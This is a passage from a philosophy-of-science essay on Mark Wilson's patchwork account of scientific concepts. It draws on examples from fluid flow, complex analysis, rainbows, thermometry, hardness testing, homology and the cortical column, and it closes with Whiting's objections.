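In open air, "the speed of the air here" has a settled meaning. You can release smoke and time its movement.

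*Prolongation* is extending a word step by step from settled cases to nearby new ones, often by calculation. Wilson likes a remark attributed to the mathematician Leonhard Euler, that "our pencils often prove wiser than ourselves". For example, eighteenth-century mathematicians learned to calculate the flow of an ideal, frictionless fluid right up to the surface of a solid body. For a wing moving at 20 metres per second, this might give a flow speed of 25 metres per second at a point on its upper surface. Faster flow means lower pressure, here by ½ × 1.2 × (25² − 20²), or 135 pascals, and gauges on a real wing show about the same drop.

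**Property dragging.** The air that touches a wing does not move along it. The 25 metres per second is the speed a few millimetres out, so "the speed at the surface" had come to refer to a different property from the one its users had in mind. They could not detect the difference from the pressures, because pressure hardly changes across so thin a layer. Using the true speed of the touching air would have given the wrong pressure, 240 pascals above that of the open air instead of 135 below it. Wilson calls this kind of case *semantic mimicry*, where a method of reasoning works because of a different fact about the world from the one that seems to explain its success.

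In 1752, Jean d'Alembert found that the frictionless calculation also implied that there is no drag on a body moving steadily through a fluid. That prediction is plainly false. Physicists argued for much of the next century about whether a fluid slides along a solid boundary or sticks to it.

In 1904 Prandtl gave the thin layer next to the wall its own equations, which include viscosity. On the glider, 30 centimetres behind the wing's front edge, this layer is a little over 2 millimetres thick. Engineers still use the frictionless equations outside it, but they now take "surface speed" to mean the speed at the layer's outer edge. Wilson uses the term *lift* for this kind of repair, which replaces a troublesome boundary with a patch of its own.

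Engineers could have dropped the phrase "surface speed" instead. Brandom explains that, for Wilson, several considerations influence how a word is used at this stage, including trusted measurements, inferences people want to keep, and ease of calculation, and that it is often an open question which should prevail. In this case, engineers kept the phrase because the inference from speed to pressure was too useful to lose.

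Wilson doesn't regard property dragging as a defect that a more careful language would avoid. The example of the wing mostly supports him, because the dragged use gave good values for pressure long before anyone could have explained it correctly. But it also left the best theory of flow unable, for a century and a half, to explain why rowing a boat takes effort.

### Once round zero

Wilson's model for words like "ave" is the square root of a complex number, which is simple enough to work through exactly. Complex numbers are points on a plane, with the ordinary numbers along the horizontal axis and the multiples of *i*, the square root of −1, along the vertical one. Each complex number has a distance from zero and an angle, measured anticlockwise from the positive horizontal axis. To multiply two complex numbers, you multiply their distances and add their angles, so taking a square root halves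 the angle.

Start at *z* = 1, where √*z* = 1, and walk once round zero on a circle of radius 1, letting the root change smoothly as you go:

| Angle of *z* | *z* | √*z* |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 90° | *i* | 0.71 + 0.71*i* |
| 180° | −1 | *i* |
| 270° | −*i* | −0.71 + 0.71*i* |
| 360° | 1 | −1 |

You are back at 1, but the root is now −1. Every row is correct, since −1 squared is also 1. A second lap brings the root back to 1. If you had walked clockwise, you would have reached *z* = −1 with a root of −*i* instead of *i*. A loop that doesn't go round zero leaves the root unchanged.

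Mathematicians carry out this walk by *analytic continuation*. Close to 1, the root is given by the series

√(1 + *h*) = 1 + *h*/2 − *h*²/8 + …,

which works as long as *h* is less than 1 in size. Pick a point inside that disc, work out the series for the root around the new point, and you get a second disc that reaches a little further. The two series agree wherever the discs overlap. Erkan quotes Wilson's description of this as "pushing functional meaning from one local domain into another".

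One way to tidy up the result is to forbid crossing the negative axis. Each number then has one root, but two neighbouring numbers near −1, on either side of the axis, have roots close to *i* and −*i*. Bernhard Riemann instead replaced the plane with a surface that Brandom compares to a parking garage. For the square root it has two levels, and each lap around zero takes you to the other level. The logarithm needs infinitely many levels, because every lap adds 2π*i* to it.

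Words resemble the square root in only one respect, which is that the result can depend on the route taken. Brandom says that a sample's hardness can depend on whether the tester started from brittle or malleable materials, much as the value of the square root at −1 depends on the route used to reach it. But the tester has some freedom at each step, while the mathematician has none, because the root's values on the first small disc determine its values along every possible route. The square root therefore has as much "semantic finality" as anyone could ask for, yet it still has no single value at *z* = 1. The classical picture combines two claims, that a word's use is settled in advance and that the word names one thing, and the square root shows that the first can hold without the second.

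### A formula that changes across a line

Wilson's other mathematical example concerns rainbows. A bright rainbow sometimes has faint extra arcs inside the main one. In 1838 the astronomer George Airy found a function, now written Ai(*x*), whose square gives the brightness at each position *x* across the bow, with positive *x* on the dark side. It was hard to calculate because the usual series needs thirteen or fourteen terms before it shows even the first extra arc (Freiberger 2021, *Stokes's phenomenon*).

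In 1850 George Gabriel Stokes found approximations that are far quicker to use. If ζ stands for ⅔|*x*|^(3/2), their leading terms are

Ai(*x*) ≈ e^(−ζ) / (2√π *x*^¼) for large positive *x*,

Ai(*x*) ≈ sin(ζ + π/4) / (√π |*x*|^¼) for large negative *x*.

Both formulas are accurate even fairly close to zero. At *x* = 2 the first gives 0.0360 and the true value is 0.0349, and at *x* = −2 the second gives 0.215 and the true value is 0.227. The first formula describes steady fading, which makes "It's further from the bow, so it's dimmer" a safe inference on the dark side. The second describes fringes, and the inference fails on that side because the brightness falls to zero at *x* = −2.34 and then rises again, even though "brightness" means the same thing on both sides.

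Stokes wanted to know how one formula turns into the other. A sine is the sum of two exponentials, so the second formula has one more exponential than the first. Both formulas go to infinity at *x* = 0, which hides the change. Freiberger's sequel, *Stokes' phenomenon* (2021), describes how Stokes avoided zero by going around it through the complex numbers. On the positive axis there is one small exponential. It grows as the angle increases and is largest at 120°, where the second exponential appears. By 180° the two are equal in size, and together they produce the fringes. At 240° one of them disappears. The lines at 120° and 240° are now called Stokes lines.

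Stokes tested this at two points, one on each side of the first line and both 4.16 from zero. At 90°, the first exponential alone, with its series of corrections, was accurate to about two parts in ten million. At 150°, it was wrong by about three parts in ten thousand, and adding the second exponential removed nearly all the error. *Stokes' phenomenon; smoothing a victorian discontinuity* (Berry, 1988) reprints his figures.

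Stokes believed that the second exponential appears suddenly. He wrote that it "enters as it were into a mist" and comes out changed. Mathematicians saw the change as a jump for over a century, as Howls, King and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothing of the higher-order Stokes phenomenon*, recount, until Berry showed that it is smooth. The fraction of the second exponential that is present is

*S* = (1/√π) ∫ e^(−*t*²) d*t*, taken from −∞ to σ,

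where σ measures how far you are past the line. At Stokes's two points σ is −2 and +2, so *S* is about 0.002 and 0.998. (Berry prints 0.005 and 0.995, apparently having dropped a factor of a half.) Stokes had simply looked too far from the line to see the transition. At his distance from zero, *S* takes about 29 degrees to rise from 10 to 90 percent. At a distance of 100 it takes less than 3, so the mist does thin out, as he expected.

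Leaving out the second exponential after crossing the line causes no noticeable error at first. At Stokes's distance, the second exponential is about one eighty-thousandth the size of the first on the line, but it is just as large 60 degrees further on. A check at the boundary between two patches can therefore miss an error that becomes serious well inside the next patch.

### Four kinds of façade

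De Benedetto collects Wilson's names for the ways in which patches can fit together.

| Kind | What the word names | Permitted inferences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | The same property throughout | The same throughout | "Mass" for slow, everyday bodies |
| Uneven | Different properties in some patches | Differ | Air speed "at the surface" of a wing |
| Stokes | The same property throughout | Differ | Brightness near a rainbow |
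| Ghost property | A different property in every patch, with none in common | Differ | "Hardness" |

A flat façade is in effect a single patch. Wilson's main example of an uneven façade is "force", but if every force is a flow of momentum, it is a weaker example than he suggests. "Weight" is a safer one.

Rivers are a good example of a Stokes façade, though Bokulich does not use the term. She describes a 1965 paper in which the geomorphologists Stanley Schumm and Robert Lichty sorted a river's properties by timescale. Over the past thousand years, the average flow of water and sediment has determined the channel's shape. Over a single year, that shape is fixed and determines how the water flows. The channel's shape is the same property on both timescales, but its causal relation to the flow is reversed.

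Each kind needs a different repair. If a façade is uneven, people can give the properties separate names, as physicists did with mass and weight. New names don't help with a Stokes façade, because there is only one property to name. Users need to know where each inference stops working. With a ghost property, separate names leave the old word with nothing of its own to refer to, but the word may still be useful, as "hard" is for everyday comparisons.

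### Patches as sets

De Benedetto tries to make all this precise by adapting *structuralism*, a programme in the philosophy of science that represents a theory as a collection of mathematical structures instead of a list of statements. Its basic unit, the *theory-element*, corresponds roughly to a single law together with its uses. He matches its components to those of a patch:

- the potential models, all the structures of which it makes sense to ask whether they obey the law, are the patch's vocabulary;
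- the models, those that do obey it, are its domain;
- the constraints, which specify the potential models that may be combined (two descriptions of one particle must assign it the same force, for example), are its tools of reasoning;
- the links to other theory-elements are its principles of translation;
- the intended applications are its boundaries.

There are also partial potential models, which are potential models stripped of their theoretical quantities.

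In standard structuralism, a theory is a hierarchy. One theory-element *specializes* another if the two have the same potential and partial potential models, and if the first one's models, constraints, links and applications are all subsets of the second one's. Every special law is thus a narrower version of a general one, which is just what Wilson denies. De Benedetto therefore defines a *weak specialization*. The potential and partial potential models must still be the same, and the applications must still be a subset. But the models, the constraints and the links of the two theory-elements need only overlap, which means having at least one member in common:

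*M*(T′) ∩ *M*(T) ≠ ∅, in place of *M*(T′) ⊆ *M*(T).

Take four potential models, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each of which assigns different forces to some particles. Let three patches have the same intended applications and overlapping links, with these models:

| Patch | Models |
|---|---|
| P | *a*, *b* |
| Q | *b*, *c* |
| R | *c*, *d* |

Q specializes P weakly, because they share *b*, but not in the standard sense, because *c* is not a model of P. De Benedetto says that a word has different meanings in two directly connected patches if neither patch's set of functions for the word includes the other's. P has the forces of *a*, which Q lacks, and Q has those of *c*, which P lacks, so "force" changes its meaning between them and the façade is uneven. The three patches together meet his definition of a ghost property, since each pair differs in this way and no model belongs to all three. In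 a Stokes façade, the patches would have the same models but different constraints. For example, one patch might allow *a* to be combined with *b* but not with *c*, while the other might allow *a* to be combined with *c* but not with *b*.

The resulting network is a directed graph, not a partially ordered set as De Benedetto calls it. In a partial order, two different things can't each stand in the relation to the other, but P and Q are weak specializations of each other. De Benedetto himself says that the relation is "not anti-symmetric", and he needs this to allow loops like the one that leads from point masses through elastic bodies and back to point masses. A partial order must also be transitive, and this relation isn't. R weakly specializes Q, and Q weakly specializes P, but R and P have no model in common. Nothing else in his account depends on the network being an order.

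One of his conditions, that the constraints overlap, also rules nothing out. By definition, every constraint allows each potential model taken alone, so two theory-elements with the same potential models always have overlapping constraints, however much they disagree about which models may be combined.

His test for a change of meaning is harder to repair. Suppose one laboratory's thermometer works from 0 to 60°C and another's from 40 to 100°C, and each laboratory's models include only temperatures it can measure. The two sets of models overlap but neither includes the other, so "temperature" would count as having two meanings. De Benedetto could reply that a thermometer's range belongs with the intended applications, not the models. This is sensible, but someone can sort the differences that way only after deciding that both thermometers measure the same property. The test can also treat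 two properties as one. Inertial mass (resistance to acceleration) and gravitational mass always have the same value, so their functions match, although Newton's theory treats them as separate properties.

His own application to viscous fluids has the same limitation. He accepts Wilson's claim that "force" names a different property there, and on that basis assumes that the two sets of force functions are incomparable. The formal model is a clear way to record that a word has shifted, but we still need physics to determine whether it has.

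## When a word may be carried into a new regime

A shift in a word's meaning is hardest to detect when nobody has a trusted way to measure anything in the new conditions. The American physicist Percy Bridgman had this problem for most of his career. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. All the known gauges broke down, so he had to devise new ones to measure the pressures he had reached.

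The most direct pressure gauge is a loaded piston. If it takes 10,000 newtons to hold down a piston with an area of 10 square millimetres, the fluid beneath it is at one gigapascal, or about 10,000 atmospheres. But at high pressures pistons leak and cylinders stretch. Above about 13,000 atmospheres, Bridgman relied on a coil of manganin, a copper alloy whose electrical resistance rises by about 0.23 percent for every 1,000 atmospheres. He had checked the coil against a piston at lower pressures, and he assumed its resistance would keep rising at the same rate. When he reported 20,000 atmospheres, he had observed a rise in resistance of about 4.6 percent.

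### A concept for every instrument

In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) concluded that a concept is "synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". We find the length of a house by laying a rod along it repeatedly, and the distance to the Moon by timing light. He held that these are two concepts, which strictly should have two names, and that a concept has no meaning where nobody has done the experiments. On this view, any statement about such a region is a loose extrapolation that only later experiments can justify.

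Bridgman took the idea from Albert Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. Physicists had assumed that "at the same time" meant the same for events on two planets as for events in one room. Einstein saw that judging distant events takes a different procedure, such as checking whether light from both reaches a point midway between them at the same moment. He also saw that observers in relative motion get different answers. Bridgman thought physicists would have been open to this discovery if they had paid attention to their procedures.

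The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that this view would multiply concepts of length and temperature without end. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol one would measure different things, and science could not reach a simple, unified account of nature. In his own example of measuring a moving streetcar, Bridgman asked whether to run and jump on from behind with the measuring stick or let the car pick you up from in front. We believe the choice makes no difference, but on a strict reading these are two sets of operations and so two concepts.

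Another objection to the strict view is that if a gauge defines a quantity, its readings can't be wrong. If the manganin coil defined pressure above 13,000 atmospheres, Bridgman would have had no reason to worry about whether its resistance kept rising at the same rate. But he did worry about such things, and he didn't hold to the strict view. He let physicists keep one name for two procedures that agree, within experimental error, wherever both work. In 1938 he admitted that what he had said about synonymy went too far when taken out of context.

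### Temperatures beyond mercury

Novick and Haueis summarise two conditions that the philosopher Hasok Chang has proposed for a word to keep its meaning in a new range. The old and new measurement methods must give matching numbers where their ranges overlap, and familiar assumptions about what makes the quantity rise or fall must also hold in the new range.

Chang's example is Josiah Wedgwood, an eighteenth-century English potter who wanted to measure the heat of his kilns. Mercury boils at 674°F, far below the temperatures he needed to measure. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, so he made a scale that set red heat at zero and assumed that clay shrinks in proportion to the rise in temperature above that point. This scale didn't overlap with mercury's, so he linked the two through the expansion of a piece of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures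 and with clay just above red heat. He concluded that red heat was about 1,077°F and that each clay degree equalled 130°F.

| Event | Clay degrees | Wedgwood's conversion | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver melts | 28 | 4,717°F | 1,763°F |
| Wrought iron welds | 90 | 12,777°F | about 2,400°F |
| Cast iron melts | 130 | 17,977°F | about 2,200°F |

His clay scale put his air furnace at 21,877°F, about twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. The overlaps covered only the bottom of that scale, so they did not prevent the error. Between red heat and the melting point of silver, clay shrinks on average about five times as much per degree as he had assumed.

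The chemist John Frederic Daniell found the mistake by applying what amounts to Chang's causal condition. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that they melt very soon after reaching bright red heat. The extra fuel and draught could not account for a rise of more than 3,600 degrees in that time. Daniell also argued that iron hot enough to weld is already starting to melt, so cast iron couldn't need another 5,000 degrees to melt.

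The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that such arguments need neither a thermometer for the new range nor a theory of heat. They depend on rough knowledge, such as that a steady fire keeps heating a crucible up to some limit, and that a hot thing and a cold thing in contact approach the same temperature. This knowledge can be made roughly quantitative. Suppose 100 grams of iron at welding heat is dropped into two litres of cool water, and iron's heat capacity is treated as constant. The water should warm by about 38°C if the iron is at 12,777°F, but by only about 7°C if it is at 2,400°F.

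Later instruments that used the expansion of platinum or air agreed fairly well with each other and gave far lower values for all these temperatures. "Temperature" therefore met both of Chang's conditions in the end, and we can reasonably say the word kept its meaning.

Other words can satisfy the conditions and still have more than one way to go on. One of Bridgman's examples is a driver who works out her speed from the milestones on the road and the clock on her dashboard. Someone standing at the roadside would use clocks on the road instead. Einstein's theory implies that a moving clock runs slow, so if the roadside speed is *v* and the speed of light is *c*, the driver's figure is

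*v* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

At 30 metres per second, the two figures differ by about five parts in 10¹⁵. At 60 percent of the speed of light, the driver measures 75 percent, and at 99 percent she measures about seven times the speed of light. Both procedures agree with every ordinary measurement of speed, so we can't use the overlap condition to choose between them.

We can't use causal assumptions to choose between the methods either, because those assumptions conflict. We expect a body's speed to increase without limit as we give it more energy, but only the speed measured by the driver's method does. Yet that method gives light an infinite speed, which Bridgman also found unnatural. He concluded that "all sorts of phenomena cannot at the same time be treated simply". Physicists now use both quantities and reserve the word "velocity" for the one measured from the roadside.

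Meeting Chang's conditions also doesn't guarantee that a word still names the same property. Novick and Haueis point out that rubber gauges and metal indenters meet both conditions on nylon, although they respond to different properties. The conditions are more useful for detecting a bad extension than for showing that a good one has preserved the property.

### What makes a patch legitimate

The philosopher Philipp Haueis allows for such shifts of property. He describes a patch by the scale of what people are describing, the technique they use, the property the technique responds to, and the domain of things the word applies to. In the Brinell test, the scale is that of a dent a few millimetres across, the technique is pressing in a ball, the property is yield stress, and the domain is metals. Measurement is central to this four-part patch, while De Benedetto's five-part patch consists mainly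 of vocabulary and rules of inference.

In *A Generalized Patchwork Approach to Scientific Concepts*, Haueis (2021) counts a word with several such patches as legitimate if the techniques give reliable results, the domains are homogeneous, and the properties are significant for describing, classifying or explaining how things behave.

Wedgwood's clay fails the reliability test because its shrinkage also depends on how long it stays in the fire. Rebound hardness passes the homogeneity test if its domain is steels, but not if it also includes rubbers. Defining a steel bar's hardness as the pitch it makes when struck would fail the significance test. The measurements would be reliable, but the pitch depends mostly on the bar's dimensions and hardly at all on whether a smith has hardened it.

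These tests are useful for judging a patch that people have already explored, but less so in advance, because you can't know that a domain is homogeneous until you have tried the technique on a fair sample of it. Testing one specimen of a new material, for example, isn't enough to establish a patch.

### Recipes for extending a word

If hardness is a different property in different patches, something else has to unite the patches. Novick and Haueis propose a *general reasoning strategy*, an abstract recipe for applying a concept. Different techniques carry out the recipe in different domains. For "hardness", the recipe is to find a measurable form of resistance to mechanical interference and a way to assign values to it. Pressing a ball into steel and rubbing sand against it both follow this recipe, even when they rank two knives differently. The recipe can therefore unite patches that fail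 Chang's overlap condition.

One recipe needn't cover every patch. Biologists use "homology" for the correspondence between a bat's wing and a mole's digging limb, which both descend from the limb of a common ancestor. The main recipe is to look for parts that can form lines of descent and record the different states these parts take. Anatomists do this by comparing the position and structure of limbs, and geneticists do it by lining up DNA sequences. But biologists also call the vertebrae in one spine homologous, even though no vertebra is the ancestor of another. On one account, the vertebrae are homologous because they share a network of genes that builds each of them, and the bat's limb corresponds to the mole's because both animals inherited such a network. A recipe about descent thus connects the use of "homology" for genes with its use for limbs, and a recipe about development connects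 its use for limbs with its use for vertebrae.

The recipe for hardness allows more uses of the word than people actually make. Honey resists stirring, and engineers measure that resistance as viscosity, but nobody says that honey is harder than water. Novick and Haueis could reply that a recipe only makes a new use possible. Whether people adopt it also depends on their purposes, what they notice first, and whether they prefer to coin a new word.

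The same looseness limits the recipe as a guide to new cases. When manufacturers first wanted to measure the hardness of plastics, the recipe ruled out measuring melting points but allowed them to measure stiffness, yield stress or wear. They chose among these according to their practical needs. For an eraser, the recipe rules out a Brinell test, because there is no dent to measure, but it still allows durometer, rebound and abrasion tests. The recipe would give a single answer only if just one technique in the new domain both followed it and served the users' purpose. Novick and Haueis give no example in which the recipe alone does this, and they don't claim that it can.

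A recipe can more easily justify refusing to extend a word. Some biologists tried to extend "homology" to chemical features by testing how strongly blood serum from one species reacted with material from another. Willi Hennig, who founded the modern method for reconstructing family trees, insisted that such features must form recognisable series of transformations. He found the serum tests too coarse to tell goats from sheep. They also gave inconsistent results for different parts of the same organism. For example, a serum for rye pollen reacted with wheat seeds but not with the plant's other organs. Hennig objected to these techniques but left open whether better ones would make the extension work.

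### Keeping or dropping a split word

Some philosophers think scientists should stop using words that have split. Taylor and Vickers (2017), in *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, list twenty candidates, including "species", "memory" and "acid". An acid gives up hydrogen ions on one standard definition and accepts a pair of electrons on another. Boron trifluoride contains no hydrogen, so it is an acid only on the second. Taylor and Vickers explain such splits much as Wilson does. Scientists adopt a word when they know only a few phenomena, later find others that are closely related but subtly different, and reuse the word because it has already worked.

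They recommend dropping a word in some discussions and keeping it in others. The case for dropping it is stronger when the word has many theoretical roles and when an argument depends heavily on it. For example, the philosophers Mathias Frisch and Gordon Belot disagree about whether classical electrodynamics is inconsistent. They mean almost the same thing by "classical electrodynamics", but the small difference reverses the answer. Frisch and Belot could avoid the problem by listing some equations and asking whether those are consistent. In contrast, mathematicians can keep "geometry", which has also split, because no formal proof depends on what the word means.

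By this standard, people can still say that steel is harder than butter, but they should drop the word "hard" when they compare a new form of carbon with diamond.

Haueis replies that scientists who respect his three tests can keep the word and still avoid confusion. The two positions differ less than their labels suggest, because both can accept that someone who asks whether lead or nylon is harder needs to be told which property is at issue.

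Haueis (2022), in *Revising scientific concepts with multiple meanings*, argues that scientists have other choices besides keeping a word or abandoning it. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, discuss the example of "hierarchy" in brain science. Neuroscientists traditionally rank brain areas by the kind of information they represent, with simple features at the bottom. More recently they have also ranked them by how central they are in the network of connections. V4, an area that handles colour and complex shapes, is in the middle of the traditional visual hierarchy, but in data from macaque monkeys it has the most connections of any area. Researchers could treat the network measures as extra detail about the old hierarchy, replace the old ranking with the new one, or keep both for different questions. V4 is a problem for the first option. Keeping both rankings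 seems best, since how much influence an area has is a different question from what it represents.

Novick and Haueis (2021), in *Conceptual Patchworks and Conceptual Housekeeping*, argue that tolerance should be the default. They study two cases in which scientists themselves decided a word had become too messy and cleaned it up. One was "sequence homology", which molecular biologists began to use in the late 1960s for the degree of similarity between two molecules. If two stretches of DNA match at eight positions out of ten, they have 80 percent sequence homology in this sense. Critics immediately objected that homology means shared ancestry, and that homologous parts can differ greatly, as a bat's wing and a dugong's fin do.

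Defenders of "sequence homology" admitted that the use was deviant, but said overall similarity was the best evidence of molecular ancestry they could get. It was good enough for Carl Woese to identify a third domain of life in 1977, alongside bacteria and organisms with cell nuclei. In 1987 eleven prominent scientists published a critique in the journal *Cell*, and the usage largely disappeared. Their arguments were the same as in the 1960s, but biologists could now sequence genes easily and identify corresponding stretches even where these differed. Novick and Haueis conclude that you can't tell from a word's structure alone whether it needs cleaning up.

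Rose Novick has also questioned an assumption that both sides share, that a complicated concept is worth keeping only if it is useful. People usually extend a word before they know how the new domain works, so the complexity arises as a by-product. By the time they discover it, they have learned to tell the uses apart by context, and changing everyone's habits would take more effort than it saved. The complexity may persist because it does little harm, much as some DNA persists without benefiting its carrier. This is plausible for specialists who work within one patch, but less reassuring when someone compares things across patches, for example by asking whether there are more species of microbes than of larger organisms.

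### The cortical column

In 1955 the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered fine glass electrodes straight down into the area of a cat's cortex that handles touch. The neurons near each electrode all responded to the same kind of touch. Mountcastle inferred that the cells formed vertical columns, and suggested that these might be an elementary unit of the cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel extended the idea to vision in work that won them a Nobel Prize. The term now has at least three uses, which Haueis's scheme separates:

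| Use | Scale | Technique | Property | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minicolumn | Radius of about 0.03 mm | Staining cells | Vertical bands of connected cells | Proposed for the whole cortex |
| Column | About 0.5 mm | Electrode going straight down | The same response all the way down | Touch area in cats and macaques, among others |
| Hypercolumn | 1–2 mm | Electrode going in at a slant | Responses that shift in a regular sequence | Primary visual cortex, among others |

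According to Novick and Haueis, the shared recipe for identifying a column is to find a vertical structure in the cortex and show that its neurons have relevantly similar functions. In 1970 Thomas Woolsey and Hendrik Van der Loos found barrel-shaped clusters of cells in the touch area of mice, one for each large whisker. Mountcastle counted neurons as similar in function if they responded to the same place on the body, so he considered the barrels columns. Hubel and Wiesel applied the same recipe but thought that such a map of the body was only the background on which columns were built, so they did not count the barrels as columns. Many neuroscientists sided with Mountcastle because barrels made it more likely that the cortex had a standard building block, but later comparisons between species led researchers to favour Hubel and Wiesel's view.

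Haueis and Margulies say the central goal of the concept "cortical column" was to identify this building block, a separate anatomical unit that performs the same computation all over the cortex. They propose that scientists should retire a concept when it persistently fails to serve its central goal, even after better methods and new interpretations. "Cortical column" has had three persistent problems of this kind.

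- **Missing boundaries.** Responses change abruptly about every half millimetre, but stained tissue shows no borders there. In 1978 Mountcastle proposed the minicolumn as a smaller unit, on the grounds that its vertical connections are stronger than its horizontal ones. Better methods then showed that about 90 percent of synapses link to neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre away from the minicolumn.
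- **Responses without columns.** In the primary auditory cortex, maps of different features of sound are often confined to particular layers and don't extend from top to bottom.
- **Variation between and within species.** Rats have cells that are highly selective for the orientation of a line, but no orientation columns. Cats have whiskers but no barrels, while guinea pigs have barrels but don't use their whiskers to explore. In about 30 percent of the squirrel monkeys that researchers examined, the visual cortex had no columns for the left and right eyes.

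The variation is the most damaging of these because a building block shouldn't be optional, and the variation suggests that an animal can do without columns and lose nothing obvious.

Columns can exist even if the concept is retired. *The Death of the Cortical Column* (Haueis 2020) argues that the term refers to several kinds of structure, and that column research is still useful as a guide and a cautionary tale. Scientists can still use columns to check whether a new brain scanner resolves fine detail, or study how columns develop and evolve. Whether the concept failed therefore depends on which goal counts as central. If neuroscientists had wanted the term only for calibrating scanners, it would have been a success.

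Replacing a concept makes sense only if the goal it served is still worth pursuing and the new concept avoids the old one's problems. The leading candidate to replace the column is the "canonical microcircuit", a standard wiring pattern between types of neuron that excite or inhibit each other. It has no fixed boundary and doesn't require neighbouring cells to respond alike, so missing borders and layered maps don't count against it. But it avoids these problems partly because it is a weaker claim, and nobody yet knows whether the same circuit occurs in all mammals. The neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams doubt that there is a common building block to find, and recommend describing the circuits of each area separately, which would leave "cortical column" without a successor.

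## Objections and rival accounts

Philosophers disagree about whether to keep split words, but both sides agree that such words name several properties. A defender of the classical picture can question that. In his review of Wilson's main book, Whiting argues that the picture consists of several claims, and that its defenders can give up some and keep the rest. For example, they needn't believe that people acquire a vocabulary when young and keep it largely unchanged. Brandom is much more sympathetic to Wilson, but he also finds Wilson's "classical framework" too monolithic to be more than a rhetorical foil.

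### A meaning that nobody knows

Wilson relies heavily on cases in which speakers can't tell whether a word applies. Whiting objects that these cases show only what speakers don't know, and that the word's meaning could settle whether it applies even if they don't realize it.

Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke popularized the view that "gold" always referred to whatever underlying nature the familiar samples share. Ancient goldsmiths knew nothing about atomic numbers, but if they mistook another metal for gold, a modern chemist can show the error by checking whether its atoms have 79 protons. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that on this view speakers can count on future science to find the word's boundary and correct their mistakes.

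The view is less helpful with glassy water, because scientists already know the underlying nature of ordinary ice. Putnam thought that the important properties of a solid are normally what it is made of and how its parts are arranged. Glassy water has the same molecules as ordinary ice but in a different arrangement, so his criterion doesn't settle whether it is ice.

Whiting is right that ignorance is compatible with a fixed meaning, and he claims no more than that. But anyone who thinks there is an unknown fact about whether the word applies to the glass still has to explain what settled it, and neither past use nor chemistry seems to have done so.

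Later use is another candidate for what fixes a word's meaning. Jackman (2004) offers this idea in *Temporal externalism and epistemic theories of vagueness* to philosophers who think that even a word like "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can know. Their critics ask how such a loose word could have acquired one, and why nobody can find it. Jackman argues that both questions assume that only use up to the present determines meaning. If future use counts too, part of what determines the boundary hasn't happened yet, which would explain why nobody can find it. This keeps the fixed meaning but gives up the classical claim that a speaker who understands a word has already grasped what settles its use.

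### A new meaning each time

Whiting also offers defenders of the classical picture a rule for cases where a word's use seems to have shifted. The word keeps its content if the new use accords with the established understanding of it, and otherwise it acquires a new content. Both outcomes are compatible with the classical picture. Wilson mentions this reply, but Whiting finds no argument against it in Wilson's book.

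The rule works well when people change a word deliberately. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, which can naturally be described as giving the word a new meaning.

The rule works less well for Edwin, the islander who has to decide whether an aeroplane is an "ave". In one history he calls it an "ave", and in the other he refuses to. The rule implies that he changes the word's meaning in one of these histories, but his earlier behaviour doesn't show which, because it is the same in both.

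Gradual shifts raise a similar problem. As "hard" is applied to rubber, then nylon, then steel, no single step obviously changes its meaning. A defender of fixed meanings can insist that one step did and nobody noticed. But people value fixed meanings partly because they can then check an argument for equivocation by thinking about what they mean, and they can't do this if meanings change unnoticed.

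The rule also covers only change over time, but rubber makers and steelmakers use "hard" for different properties at the same time. De Benedetto and La Rosa note in *Patches, Patchworks, and Epsilon Terms* (2024) that philosophers traditionally expected a scientific word to change its meaning only in a scientific revolution, while on accounts like Wilson's its meaning can differ between parts of a single theory. To account for the rubber and steel case, the defender has to say that "hard" has two meanings at once.

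### Does truth depend on us?

Whiting's most serious worry is that Wilson's account may conflict with realism, the view that the world is as it is whatever we think or want. On this account, correct claims in different patches can contradict each other, and which patch we use depends partly on our purposes. What we can truly say about the world then seems to depend partly on us, which Whiting finds "alarmingly anti-realist". Wilson denies this consequence, but Whiting isn't sure Wilson can do so consistently.

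Our purposes determine which fact the word "softer" reports, but they don't change the facts, and this answers part of the worry. A plumber choosing a washer may say that nylon is softer than lead because it is less stiff, while an engineer choosing a bearing may say that lead is softer than nylon because it yields at a lower stress. These sentences contradict each other, but the facts behind them don't, and both facts would hold if nobody had ever made a washer or a bearing.

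This account makes it harder to say what "true" means. If it meant only "correct by the rules of the local patch", then engineers who used the frictionless equations could never have been wrong about the air touching a wing. Wilson avoids this problem by holding that we use "true" and "refers" to compare patches and correct them. He told Marshall that his view of truth is closer in spirit to the philosopher Anil Gupta's "revision theory" than to the logician Alfred Tarski's better-known schema.

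Tarski's schema pairs each sentence with a restatement of it. For example, "The granite is under a stress of 100 megapascals" is true if and only if the granite is under a stress of 100 megapascals. This doesn't help someone whose two submodels give different values for the stress. Gupta treats such pairings as a rule for revising guesses about which sentences are true. You start with a guess, apply the rule to get a new one, and repeat. The verdicts on many sentences settle, while the verdict on "This sentence is false" flips back and forth forever. The calculation for the two mine pillars settled in a similar way. The comparison is only suggestive, since the modellers were revising a number and Gupta's rule revises verdicts on sentences.

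The matching schema for reference is that "red" applies to a thing if and only if the thing is red. Liston (2005), in *Does "rabbit" refer to rabbits?*, argues that we have little reason to trust every instance of this schema, because our confidence in it comes from local successes that may not extend everywhere. Even if every instance is correct, the schema doesn't help the explorers on a cold world who find rubies that look green and don't know whether to call them red. To apply the schema, they would already need to know whether the stones are red.

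Wilson treats a claim about what a phrase refers to as a hypothesis that can turn out to be false. Engineers, for example, were wrong about what the "speed at the surface" of a wing referred to. Their mistake makes sense only if something besides their usage and intentions helps determine the phrase's reference, which is a good reason to take Wilson's realism seriously.

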